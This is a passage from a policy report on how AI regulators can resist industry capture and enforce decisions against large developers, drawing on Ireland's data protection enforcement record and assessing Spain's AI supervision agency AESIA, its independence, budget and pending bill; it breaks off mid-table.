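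Campaign money has grown too. Birhane and colleagues report that a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. According to Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections, while groups that favoured AI safety did well. But a large fund can still influence legislators who don't want to become its next target, and legislators set the agency's budget and powers.

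An agency that relies on voluntary access is vulnerable to pressure from developers, even if it is well funded. A developer that disliked one of the UK institute's reports could share less before the next. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a result for this reason, but its alarming finding about OpenAI's Astra models agreed with OpenAI's own rating. A finding that contradicted a developer a few days before a launch would be a harder test of its independence. A legal right to access removes most of this pressure, which is a reason to legislate for it even while companies are cooperating.

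### Waiting periods

The most common safeguard is a cooling-off period before a former official may deal with the agency or work for a company it supervises. The SEC's version lasts a year for senior officials and is narrow. When its former enforcement director, Robert Khuzami, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for clients but could still advise them behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. Sheila Bair, who ran the American deposit insurer during the financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS.

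The drawbacks of such rules are better documented than their benefits. Marc Law and Cheryl Long's 2011 study of American utility commissioners found that those in states with restrictions on later employment were less likely to take private jobs afterwards, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States that adopt restrictions may differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their patent results as a case for restrictions, which could discourage talented people from joining. Bank regulators already find it harder to keep staff. Of the employees who started in 1988, 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

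A waiting period could cost an AI evaluator more than any pay rise the agency could offer. Someone who earns $142,000, about the middle of the UK institute's range, and could earn $320,000 at Anthropic would lose $320,000 by going a year without either salary. Spread over four years of service, that is $80,000 a year, more than half of the public salary. If the agency paid the old salary during the waiting year, the loss would fall to $178,000, or about $45,000 for each year of service. The cost to the agency would be modest. With 23 testing posts and 15% of staff leaving each year, it would pay at most about $490,000 a year, and less if some leavers went to universities.

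Under American law, senior bank examiners may not work for a bank they recently examined until a year after leaving their agency, but they can join another bank immediately. With only about five frontier developers, a similar rule for AI evaluators would leave someone who had worked on one company free to join the other four. It would bar an evaluator who had worked on all five from joining any of them for a year, so the agency would have to consider the rule when assigning evaluators.

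A ban on jobs at the examined company would not prevent all favouritism, though. The patent examiners also favoured firms that never hired them, so evaluators may be lenient to a developer that they only hope will make an offer. Recusing evaluators once job talks start comes too late to prevent this, but it is still worth requiring because it takes little effort. The agency should also have someone else review perhaps the last two years of files from anyone who leaves for a developer, and tell staff in advance that it will.

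A paid waiting period of six to twelve months, limited to companies the person worked on, seems about right for evaluators. The head of the agency and others who decide cases should face a longer one that covers more companies, because these officials are few, their decisions matter more to developers, and they are easier to replace than a specialist in biological weapons.

### Rotation

Rotating examiners to a different company every few years is meant to keep them from seeing one company's habits as normal. The evidence that this works is indirect. Federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same American banks reached different verdicts, but the federal examiners may have been stricter regardless of rotation.

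The main drawback of rotating examiners among developers is lost knowledge. An examiner who needs six months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models spends a quarter of their time learning if rotated every two years, and an eighth if rotated every four. A small agency may also have nobody to swap. If it has only two biology evaluators, for example, both already work on every developer.

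Rotating the person who leads the supervision of each developer, perhaps every three or four years, makes more sense than rotating the specialists. Leaders write the conclusions and deal with the company's executives, so they face the most pressure. Regular weeks back at the agency would also help examiners embedded in a company stay independent. Rotation probably does little harm to recruitment, and some evaluators would welcome a chance to see several companies from the inside.

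### Meeting logs

Publishing a list of meetings with companies has almost no effect on recruitment. The European Commission already requires its senior officials to publish theirs, which is why anyone could calculate the 77% figure. Publishing a list does not reduce influence by itself, and a list that covers only senior officials omits the dinners and informal calls that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

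The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows why agencies need complete records of informal contacts with companies. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 although its outside advisers had voted against it. Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between FDA staff and the manufacturer, Biogen, over one year, and found that the FDA had failed to record some contacts properly. Frequent contact is normal in drug reviews and doesn't prove that Biogen changed the outcome, but without a complete record the FDA could not easily show that Biogen hadn't.

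An AI agency should publish a log of every contact with developers about the substance or timing of a decision, at any level and in any setting, including conference dinners. It should leave out other messages, because an agency testing a model may exchange dozens a day with the developer's engineers, and a public list of those would be useless. The log should also include the developer's comments on draft reports and the changes the agency made in response. METR disclosed how far Anthropic's comments had changed its October review, and a public agency should do at least as much. Keeping the log would take some staff time and might make developers less frank in early conversations.

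### Paying for the other side of the argument

Developers can afford to send experts to every consultation, while a consumer group may have one person covering all of technology policy. A government can correct this by paying public-interest groups to take part. In California, groups that contribute substantially to a decision of the state's utility regulator can recover their costs from the utilities. The EU pays a consumer organisation, ANEC, to help write technical standards.

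Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* on what groups outside industry could add. They analysed 2,664 substantive comments on 40 American consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence overall than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This somewhat eases the concern that companies overwhelm officials with technical papers, at least in public consultations, though companies may save their best information for private meetings. The study also counts citations without judging their quality, and it does not show whether the evidence changed any rule.

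The analysis suggests that outside groups would use the money to supply evidence an agency can use. They would be most helpful on general questions, such as how much risk is acceptable or which harms a test should cover. They could do little about a particular unreleased model, because they cannot see the confidential file. For those cases, the agency could appoint a few outside experts with security clearance to argue against release before it decides, and publish a summary of their arguments afterwards. The money should come from the levy, and a panel independent of both the agency and the companies should choose who gets it, because groups might avoid criticising an agency that paid them. Funding these groups would make recruitment harder for the agency, since they would compete with it for the same few experts.

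### A right to publish

Because the Beim report was secret, the public could not press the New York Fed to act on it. An agency head who wants to avoid a fight with a developer can likewise keep an awkward finding private. A legal duty to publish findings within a set time makes this harder, provided that evaluators can also add dissents in their own names. Dissents address the problem Beim found, an internal consensus that weakens individual examiners' views.

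Before the FDA's advisers voted on aducanumab, the agency published documents that included a strongly critical review of the evidence by one of its own statisticians. The FDA still approved the drug, but outsiders could see that it had overruled one of its experts, and the dissent helped the later investigation. An AI agency should give a developer a short period, perhaps two weeks, to point out errors and trade secrets in a draft. The agency should then decide what to remove, whereas METR's agreement leaves that decision to Anthropic. The agency would have to leave out instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a network.

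Publication may make companies less open with the agency. The case for secrecy is weaker for frontier developers than for banks, because news of a weak bank can start a run on its deposits and developers face no such danger. It is also weaker where the agency can demand documents by law. A right to publish may help recruitment, because researchers build careers on published work and much of what they do inside a developer stays secret. The other four safeguards are unlikely to make the job more attractive.

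## Enforcing against companies larger than the agency

To make a developer change a model or pay a fine, an agency needs a decision that survives in court against a company with far more money and lawyers. Publishing a critical finding can embarrass the developer but can't force it to do either. The nearest precedent is in data protection, where Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has supervised some of the world's largest technology companies since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's European headquarters leads its supervision for the whole EU, and Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. On average, Meta's revenue over two hours in 2024 exceeded the DPC's budget for all of 2025.

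### The Irish record

The DPC has grown a great deal since the GDPR took effect:

| Year | Budget | Staff at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €11.7m | 110 |
| 2020 | €16.9m | 145 |
| 2022 | €23.2m | 196 |
| 2025 | €29.1m | 295 |

The same staff also handle complaints about Irish hospitals, schools and councils. The Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It finished four large inquiries that year, and only the one into TikTok concerned a technology company.

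Inquiries into large companies take years. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) page *Fines* lists each penalty, usually with an inquiry number that appears to give the opening date. For the ten fines on technology companies with such a number, the median inquiry took about three years and the longest just over six. The DPC opened an inquiry into the dating app Tinder in January 2020 and decided it in October 2026. Its inquiry into how Meta answers users' requests for their own data began in July 2018 and had only reached a preliminary draft by May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Irish High Court throws out Meta's challenge*.

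These are the five largest fines:

| Company | Fine | Decided | Inquiry opened | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | €1.2bn | May 2023 | 2020 | Sending users' data to the United States |
| TikTok | €530m | April 2025 | 2021 | Access to users' data from China |
| Meta (Instagram) | €405m | September 2022 | 2020 | Children's data |
| Google | €403m | 2026 | 2020 | Location data |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | €390m | December 2022 | 2018 | Personalised advertising |

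By September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A single Meta fine from 2022 accounts for €17 million of that, and Twitter is the only other technology company to have paid (€450,000). The rest came from Irish banks, councils, charities and similar bodies. In Ireland a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and the DPC cannot collect it while an appeal is pending. Companies now contest even small fines, and Tinder's owner went to court over one of €11 million, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026).

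### The critics and the DPC's reply

Other national authorities can object to a lead authority's draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, settles the dispute. Eight of the nine disputes it had settled this way by the end of 2023 concerned Irish drafts. According to The Irish Times (2023), the DPC's draft of the decision that fined Meta €1.2 billion included no fine, and the DPC added one because the board instructed it to.

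The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, concluded that Ireland was the bottleneck in European enforcement. ICCL's *5 years* (2023) calculates that the European Data Protection Board had overruled 67% of Irish decisions in EU-wide investigations, but only one decision from all other countries combined. The group also objected that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) closed 83% of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution", often with repeat offenders. When the board told the DPC to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data further, the DPC sued the board instead, and lost in January 2025.

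Helen Dixon, who led the DPC until 2024, replied that it had concluded 17 large inquiries in 2022 and imposed two-thirds of all data protection fines in Europe that year, as RTÉ reported. But the board had forced some of those fines up, which weakens her defence. A stronger defence is that the board had overruled the DPC in only six of more than 500 cross-border cases by January 2023, according to The Irish Times (2023). However, most of those cases were minor, and the critics counted only full investigations, of which Ireland had completed about nine. The critics therefore had the stronger argument on the cases that mattered most.

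The DPC also says it is badly outspent. In a budget request described in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025), it pointed out that the European Commission had 270 staff and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone. The DPC had 280 staff and €29.4 million for all its work.

Criticism of the DPC's drafts has been harder to sustain since 2023. The other authorities accepted its €310 million fine on LinkedIn in 2024 and its TikTok decision in 2025 without a formal dispute, and the board issued no binding decisions in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The DPC may have become stricter or its peers less demanding, but the collection rate has not improved.

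### Resources, law and will

ICCL's figures allow a rough comparison of what authorities spent and what they produced:

| Country | Budget in 2022 | Final cross-border decisions after an investigation, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (all authorities) | €104.2m | 60 |
| Netherlands | €28.3m | 4 |
| France | €24.3m | 54 |
| Ireland | €23.0m | 8 |
| Sweden | €12.0m | 36 |
| Luxembourg | €7.9m | 30 |

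Money does not explain much of this. France and Ireland had similar budgets, yet France completed almost seven times as many decisions. In a 2021 report, ICCL called the DPC "chronically underfunded", according to Silicon Republic's *ICCL report*. Two years later, when the Irish budget was almost five times its 2016 level, the group no longer thought funding was the main cause.

The counts are crude, however, because a reprimand to an online shop counts as much as a €225 million fine on WhatsApp, and 87% of Ireland's cross-border complaints involved eight large technology companies. The choice of measure also matters. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reports that Spain had submitted 41 draft decisions by May 2021 with a smaller budget and staff than Ireland, but ICCL's later figures show only ten final decisions after investigation for Spain.

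The law explains part of the gap. In September 2025 the French authority fined Google €325 million over cookies and advertising emails, three years after a complaint. The EDPB lists this as a national case, because the French rules on cookies and marketing emails lie outside the GDPR's system of lead authorities. France therefore did not have to wait for Ireland to act or negotiate a draft decision with other countries, as it would have had to on GDPR questions.

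The Dutch authority works under the same GDPR rules as the Irish one and had a slightly larger budget in 2022. It had made only four decisions by that year, but it then fined Uber €10 million in 2023, €290 million in 2024 and nearly €825 million in August 2026. So an authority that has made few decisions may still be working on large cases.

The will to enforce is the hardest of the three to observe. Ireland depends heavily on a few American companies for its corporation tax, which gives its government a reason to prefer a gentle regulator, but there is no public evidence that a minister ever intervened in a case. The DPC also had a respectable reason for leaving a fine out of the Meta draft. The draft already ordered Meta to stop the transfers, and the DPC thought that adding a fine would be disproportionate. The later TikTok case suggests that an order can worry a company more than a fine.

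### What happens in court

In April 2025 the DPC gave TikTok six months to bring its handling of European data into compliance or stop the transfers to China. TikTok asked the High Court to suspend both orders until its appeal was over. According to Matheson's *Raising the bar*, TikTok claimed potential irrecoverable losses of more than €1 billion and the forced relocation of thousands of employees. The court did so in November. The judge found the evidence of loss "robust" and the possible harm to users' rights "far from certain", quoted in Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The Supreme Court dismissed the DPC's appeal in April 2026, but held that courts should start from a strong presumption that a regulator's decision is valid and should take effect.

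In June 2026 the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but told the DPC to reconsider its order to stop the data transfers. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that the order is the part that matters commercially to TikTok. More than a year after the DPC's decision, TikTok could still transfer the data.

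The burden of proof shifted from TikTok to the regulator during this case. The GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it complies, and TikTok could not show that data accessed from China had protection equivalent to the EU's, so the breach was fairly easy to establish. But when TikTok asked for a suspension, the judge weighed its documented business losses against a harm that nobody could measure.

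An agency that blocks an AI model would probably face the same comparison. The developer could show the court customer contracts and revenue forecasts, while the agency would be warning of a cyberattack that had not happened. The agency should have its evidence of harm ready before it issues the order, including expert witnesses who can explain why a severe harm matters even when it is unlikely. A legislature can help by telling courts to give weight to such harms.

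LinkedIn's case has been slower still. It appealed in November 2024, and the parties agreed that the court should first settle four preliminary questions, including whether LinkedIn could introduce evidence and arguments it had never put to the DPC. The High Court ruled on the questions in April 2026, and in October the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal about them, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026). Two years after the fine, no judge has heard the main appeal. An AI law could avoid much of this delay by stating the standard of review and limiting appeals to evidence the agency saw, except for evidence the company could not have produced earlier.

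A joint European decision also lets a company go to a second court. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021 after the board demanded a higher amount, and WhatsApp challenged both the fine in Dublin and the board's decision in Luxembourg. The Court of Justice ruled in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that the Luxembourg challenge was admissible and sent it back to the lower EU court, five years after the board's decision. According to TheStory.ie, the DPC says many of the unpaid Irish fines depend on this case. Meta had already persuaded the High Court to postpone one of its Irish appeals until the Luxembourg case was over, but the DPC got the postponement reversed in May 2025.

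Companies sometimes sue before there is a decision to appeal. Meta sued over the preliminary draft in the case about users' access to their data, and lost in May 2026. Two months later it asked the High Court to halt inquiries that Ireland's media regulator had opened in May, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026).

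The DPC may not be able to afford all this. In April 2026 it had eleven fines on technology companies under appeal, and its 2025 non-pay budget was €9.8 million. If each appeal cost €1 million in outside lawyers' fees, the eleven would cost more than that entire budget. When the DPC loses, it may also have to pay the other side's legal costs, as the High Court ordered it to do after TikTok's suspension hearing. This strengthens the case for a litigation reserve large enough to cover the other side's lawyers too.

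### Deadlines and payment

A company has 28 days to appeal against a DPC decision, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). The DPC has had no comparable deadline for making one. New EU procedural rules, which apply from 2027, will generally give lead authorities 15 months to submit a draft decision, extendable by 12 months in complex cases. These limits would have shortened most of the Irish inquiries. Like the deadlines for American drug reviews, they could lead to rushed decisions, so they should be paused while a company's answers are overdue.

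Faster inquiries do little good if the appeal takes five years, especially if the company can delay payment until it ends. A company that challenges a European Commission fine normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, but in Ireland it keeps the money during the appeal. At 4% interest, postponing a €1.2 billion payment for five years is worth about €214 million, or seven times the DPC's annual budget. Unless the law adds interest to the fine, a company therefore has a strong financial reason to appeal, even with a weak case.

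Requiring payment first removes the profit from delay and is simple to write into a statute, but it does not make courts any quicker. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the final judgment came in September 2024. Zawya's *How big tech generated billions in fines, then didn't pay them* describes similar delays in France and Luxembourg.

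### Interim orders and joint investigations

An agency can sometimes change a company's behaviour within weeks by ordering it to stop a practice while the agency investigates. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later with age checks, more information for users and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

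Norway's data protection authority had a budget of about €7 million when it took on Meta over personalised advertising. In December 2022 the DPC had found that Meta lacked a valid legal basis for this advertising and fined it €390 million, but Meta switched to another doubtful legal basis. In July 2023 Norway imposed a temporary ban within its own territory, backed by a daily fine of a million kroner, under €100,000. In October the EDPB agreed to extend the ban across Europe, and Meta soon announced that it would ask users to either consent or pay to avoid the adverts. Privacy groups disliked that choice and regulators later challenged it, but the ban and the small daily fine had changed Meta's conduct more in four months than the €390 million fine had in the previous six.

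These orders worked partly because they were easy to comply with. OpenAI needed to add a few screens to a website, while TikTok would have had to reorganise its engineering. When compliance is hard, the company will go to court first. An order against a frontier model could be easy or hard to comply with. A developer can add a safeguard in days, but an order to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on would lead to a dispute on the scale of TikTok's.

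Joint investigations help with evidence more than with speed. In the latest Uber case, the French authority worked with the Dutch one on the checks, the analysis of evidence and the draft decision, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*. An authority that has helped build a case is less likely to object to the draft decision, and such objections delayed several Irish cases by months. Small AI supervisors could share evaluators in the same way. They should agree in advance which of them will sign the decision, because a decision signed by one authority would be challenged in one court.

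### Market access and the company based abroad

Ireland's Data Protection Commission can sue and be sued in Dublin because the companies it supervises have subsidiaries there. A company with no office, assets or customers in a country can ignore a fine imposed there. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. Clearview, which said it did no business in the EU, has shown little sign of paying.

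OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to keep their European customers, so a foreign regulator's strongest leverage over them is the power to take a product off the market. This leverage is greater when the market is large. A company might leave Norway in protest, but it is unlikely to leave the whole EU. The regulator also has to be willing to deprive its own public of a popular product, and the company will expect it to back down. The developer's home government may retaliate as well. In September 2025, President Trump threatened trade measures after the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion.

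A foreign agency can't use market access as leverage over a model that the developer keeps for internal use. It could still require the developer to share information about unreleased models as a condition of selling its released products, if its country's law allows that.

### Why the maximum fine says little

The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, but what a company should expect to pay depends much more on how likely the regulator is to pursue and win a case, how much of the maximum it imposes, and how long the case takes. A company with a turnover of €100 billion faces a maximum fine of €4 billion. If the regulator typically imposes a quarter of the maximum, and has a 30% chance of pursuing a given breach and a 60% chance of winning in court, the expected fine is €180 million. If the company pays eight years after the breach, that is worth about €122 million at the time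 of the breach at 5% interest, or 3% of the maximum.

Doubling the ceiling to 8% would at most double the expected cost to €244 million, and only if the regulator used the higher ceiling. Keeping the current ceiling but doubling the chance of an investigation and halving the delay would raise the expected cost to almost €300 million. These numbers are invented, but the comparison holds for a wide range of others. Raising the ceiling is the more popular reform, probably because a legislature can do it quickly and without spending money.

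### Questions about making a decision hold

- What share of its fines from the past five years has the agency collected, and how many of its orders took effect within a year?
- Must a company pay or deposit the money before it appeals?
- Do orders apply during an appeal, and what must a company prove to suspend them?
- Can a company use evidence in court that it withheld from the agency?
- How many large cases can the agency afford at once, including the other side's costs if it loses?
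- Who can step in if the agency proposes too weak a sanction?
- What would a foreign company lose by ignoring the agency, and would the government accept the loss of its product?

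## Spain's agency assessed

Spain's budget law for 2022 authorised an AI supervisor, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA). The cabinet approved its statute in August 2023, a year before the EU law it would enforce, the AI Act, entered into force. In La Moncloa's slides *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), the Spanish government describes the country as the first in Europe to have an AI supervision agency.

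AESIA has its offices in A Coruña, a port in the north-west, because the government wanted to spread state bodies beyond Madrid and the city offered a building. As a new agency, it had no experts to lose by moving, whereas the American thrift supervisors lost staff when their office moved to Dallas. But it has to persuade recruits to live far from most of Spain's technology companies. The region partly makes up for this with CiTIUS, a university research centre on AI, and one of Spain's two EU-backed "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers.

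### Who controls AESIA

*Real Decreto 729/2023* (BOE, 2023), which contains AESIA's statute, places the agency under the digital ministry and makes the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI its president. That official's department also runs much of the government's policy for promoting AI.

A nine-member governing council oversees the agency. The president chairs it, four members represent the digital ministry, and the finance and industry ministries have one each. The other two are AESIA's director and an outside expert. The government therefore has seven votes, and the digital ministry alone has five, enough to win any vote. The digital minister also appoints every member except the president.

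The council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal. Article 23 sets no term for the post and lists no grounds for dismissal. It requires expertise in AI and bars the director from other work, but makes the director answer to the president. Under article 24, the director must run the agency in line with the ministry's guidelines. The gazette's consolidated text showed no amendments in 2025, and the government still cited the 2023 decree as AESIA's statute in August 2026.

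Article 8 provides for "technical independence" based on the training, specialisation and professionalism of the staff, and for the agency to act with full autonomy. Nothing in the article prevents the ministry from using its other powers.

Suppose AESIA's staff conclude that a Spanish start-up's recruitment tool breaks the rules, and the ministry has just given that start-up a grant. The secretary of state could issue a guideline that makes such tools the agency's lowest priority, or propose a new director to a council where the ministry has enough votes to approve the appointment. Neither step requires a published reason. A director who knew this might drop the case unprompted. The EU's judges were worried about this kind of "prior compliance" in the German data protection case.

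There is no public evidence that any of this has happened. AESIA changed directors in January 2026, and Alberto Gago now holds the post. The statute sets no term for the director, so outsiders cannot tell from the law whether the previous one left early. If the term were five years, a departure after two would clearly be early.

### Supervisor and promoter

The statute lists twelve tasks for AESIA, and supervision comes eleventh. The others include stimulating the market for innovative AI, encouraging partnerships between government and business, and running a voluntary certification scheme that avoids "overregulation". AESIA moved supervision to the top of the list in its initial plan, *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), but kept the promotional work.

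One AESIA department handles certification, investigation and supervision. It also proposes annual prizes for companies that earn the agency's quality seal, and the director approves them. An official could put a company forward for a prize one year and have to investigate it the next. The American regulators of nuclear power and offshore drilling had a similar conflict until the government split them up. AESIA's conflict involves much less money, but moving responsibility for the prizes to the ministry would easily fix it.

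### A score for formal independence

The table applies Gilardi's index of formal independence to AESIA and to Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD. It treats the secretary of state as AESIA's head.

| Question | AESIA | AEPD |
|---|---|---|
| Head: length of term | None (0) | Five years (0.6) |
| Head: who appoints | Cabinet (0.25) | Cabinet and parliament (0.75) |
| Head: dismissal | At will (0) | Only on listed grounds (0.67) |
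| Head: other government posts | Yes (0) | No (1) |
| Head: renewal | No limit (0) | Once (0.5) |
| Head: law requires an independent person | No (0) | No (0) |
| **Head, average** | **0.04** | **0.59** |
| Board: the same six questions | No rule on dismissal (0.33), 0 for the rest | No governing board |
| **Board, average** | **0.06** | **–** |
| Law states the agency's independence | Yes (1) | Yes (1) |
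| Duties to the government | Fully accountable (0) | Annual report (0.67) |
| Duties to parliament | Annual report (0.67) | Annual report (0.67) |
| Who besides a court can overturn decisions | Nobody (1) | Nobody (1) |
| **Government and parliament, average** | **0.67** | **0.83** |
| Source of funds | State (0) | State and own income (0.5) |
| Control of the budget | Shared (0.33) | Shared (0.33) |
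| Internal structure | Shared (0.5) | Shared (0.5) |
| Staffing | Shared (0.5) | Shared (0.5) |
| **Money and organisation, average** | **0.33** | **0.46** |
| **Powers** | Shared with government bodies **(0.25)** | Shared with independent regional authorities **(0.75)** |
| **Overall** | **0.27** | **0.66** |

The average regulator in Gilardi's data scored 0.41, so AESIA is well below it. Some of the answers are judgement calls. AESIA's score falls to 0.22 if "technical independence" does not count as a statement of independence, and rises to 0.33 if the director counts as the head. The rise is partly because a head appointed by a board gets full marks, even if the ministry controls the board. The AEPD's score is an average of four parts instead of five because it has only an advisory council and no board. Scoring the missing board as zero would still leave the AEPD at 0.53.

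EU data protection law and a Spanish law of 2018 protect the AEPD's independence. The cabinet proposes its president after an open competition, and a parliamentary committee must approve the choice. These rules did not prevent a long delay in replacing Mar España, whose term as head ended in 2019 but who stayed on as acting head until early 2025. The main parties had agreed on successors before the competition was over, and the Supreme Court halted the process. An acting head has less security than the law intends, though the AEPD kept fining large companies throughout.

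### Staff and money

The initial plan for AESIA was 41 posts and about €5 million for 2024. A 40-person agency designed to review three frontier releases a year would need about €7 million for salaries and overhead alone. AESIA does not have to review frontier models, but it must supervise a whole country's AI products. Whether it passes the second of the four tests, being able to check information with its own experts, depends on how many of the 41 posts it has filled and how many of the people in them can examine an AI system. AESIA should publish both numbers every year.

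AESIA also has little freedom to pay more. The finance ministry decides on changes to the agency's overall budget and staff spending, and must authorise performance payments to AESIA's officials until the two ministries approve a multi-year management contract. So AESIA could not copy the UK institute's technical allowance on its own.

The Spanish government's AI governance bill, which is before parliament, would also require inspectors to be career civil servants or other staff with the legal status of a public authority. Candidates for the career civil service often study for years for competitive exams, which suits lawyers better than machine-learning engineers. AESIA could still hire engineers under ordinary contracts to support the inspectors, but the inspectors would need to understand the engineers' advice.

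In August 2026 the cabinet allowed AESIA to commit money to outside work over three years. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026) lists the purposes:

| Purpose | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management support | €500,000 | €1,000,000 | €750,000 |
| University chairs in AI | €425,000 | €900,000 | €675,000 |
| New regulatory sandbox | – | €567,180 | €960,000 |
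| Agreement with CiTIUS | €63,750 | €135,000 | €101,250 |
| Testing in real conditions | €63,750 | €135,000 | €101,250 |
| AI safety agreement | €42,500 | €90,000 | €67,500 |
| Case-file system and auxiliary services | – | €155,000 | – |
| **Total** | **€1,095,000** | **€2,982,180** | **€2,655,000** |

A third of the €6.7 million goes to management support and 3% to AI safety. The €42,500 for safety in 2026 would pay a specialist in the middle of the UK institute's salary range for about four months. AESIA's 2024 plan included a national AI safety institute that would work with its counterparts abroad. The agreement may be a first step toward that institute, but its safety budget can pay for some research and hardly any testing of advanced models.

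The €2 million for university chairs is easier to defend because it could train future evaluators and give AESIA people to consult, though academics seldom work to an investigation's deadlines. The case-file system is due in 2027, which suggests AESIA expects to handle more cases by then.

These commitments needed the cabinet's approval because Spanish law limits how much of future budgets a state agency may commit. The limit is a sensible control on spending, and there is no sign that the cabinet used it to influence AESIA's work. But ministers still saw an itemised list of the supervisor's research partners and equipment. A levy on companies, with a multi-year ceiling, would avoid this.

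### What AESIA can punish today

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that AESIA had held full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. The date and amount come from the AI Act, whose chapter on penalties began to apply that month. The Act caps fines for prohibited practices, such as social scoring, at €35 million (for large companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is more). But it leaves each member state to write its own rules on penalties, and Spain's were still in a bill.

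AESIA almost certainly cannot impose a fine under the AI Act that would survive an appeal until that bill, or something like it, becomes law. In the preamble to the bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the government argues that only a rule with the rank of a law can define offences, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. AESIA's statute is a decree, which ranks below a law. The Act's bans and ceilings on fines apply directly in Spain, so AESIA could argue that it can already fine a company for a prohibited practice, but the company could cite the government's preamble in its appeal.

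There is no public record of AESIA fining a company under the Act or ordering a system off the market. The AEPD can already fine companies whose AI misuses personal data, so for now AI companies have more reason to fear the AEPD than AESIA.

AESIA's visible work has been advice. In 2023 the government created a sandbox, where companies try out AI systems with a regulator's guidance. It chose twelve high-risk systems to take part in 2025, and AESIA published sixteen practical guides to the Act later that year. The guides probably help small firms that would struggle to interpret the law. But firms that volunteer for a sandbox have little to hide, so it gives AESIA no practice in getting information that a company wants to withhold.

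Even with full powers, AESIA would have had few rules to enforce so far. De la Serna (2026) reported in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that new transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, but that the EU postponed the protections against AI tools used in employment and migration. The delay gives Spain time to finish its law before most of AESIA's work begins.

### A bill that needs 176 votes

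The cabinet approved the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to Congress, the lower house. A dossier by the Congreso de los Diputados shows it with the economic affairs committee, where it still was in August. The bill would be an organic law, a category that Spain reserves mainly for fundamental rights and elections, so it needs an absolute majority of 176 votes in Congress. The governing coalition does not have that many votes by itself. Spain has to hold a general election by August 2027, and unfinished bills normally lapse when parliament dissolves.

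Only three of the bill's provisions need to be organic law, two on biometric identification for law enforcement and one amending the electoral law. The rest, including AESIA's fining powers, is ordinary law, which can pass with more votes for than against. If the bill stalls, the government could move AESIA's powers into a separate bill and pass them with less support.

The bill divides supervision among many bodies:

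- AESIA would supervise AI in employment, education, critical infrastructure and most essential services, along with the transparency rules and anything the bill does not assign elsewhere.
- The data protection authorities would supervise migration and border control and much of biometrics.
- The General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges, would supervise AI used by courts and police.
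- The Bank of Spain and the securities regulator would supervise credit scoring, and the insurance directorate would supervise the pricing of life and health insurance.
- Existing product regulators would supervise AI in products such as toys and lifts.

This arrangement uses existing expertise and gives the fields where the AI Act requires stronger independence to bodies that have it. But AESIA would also be the national contact point, chair a committee of all the authorities, receive every complaint and forward it within ten working days, and publish every authority's penalties. If a product regulator reported that it lacked the staff or money to supervise AI, AESIA would have to take over that supervision. The bill provides no funds for this, so an agency with 41 planned posts could have to take on the tasks of several others.

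AESIA would have no power over general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Office supervises them, and the bill's preamble excludes offences that EU law reserves for the Commission to supervise. But Article 3 lists providers of general-purpose models among those the law covers. This is probably a drafting slip that parliament should correct. AESIA would still coordinate Spain's contributions to the European AI Board on alerts about general-purpose models.

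### Whether the fines would work

The bill keeps the AI Act's highest ceiling for prohibited practices but goes below the Act elsewhere:

| Offence | Ceiling in the bill | Ceiling in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
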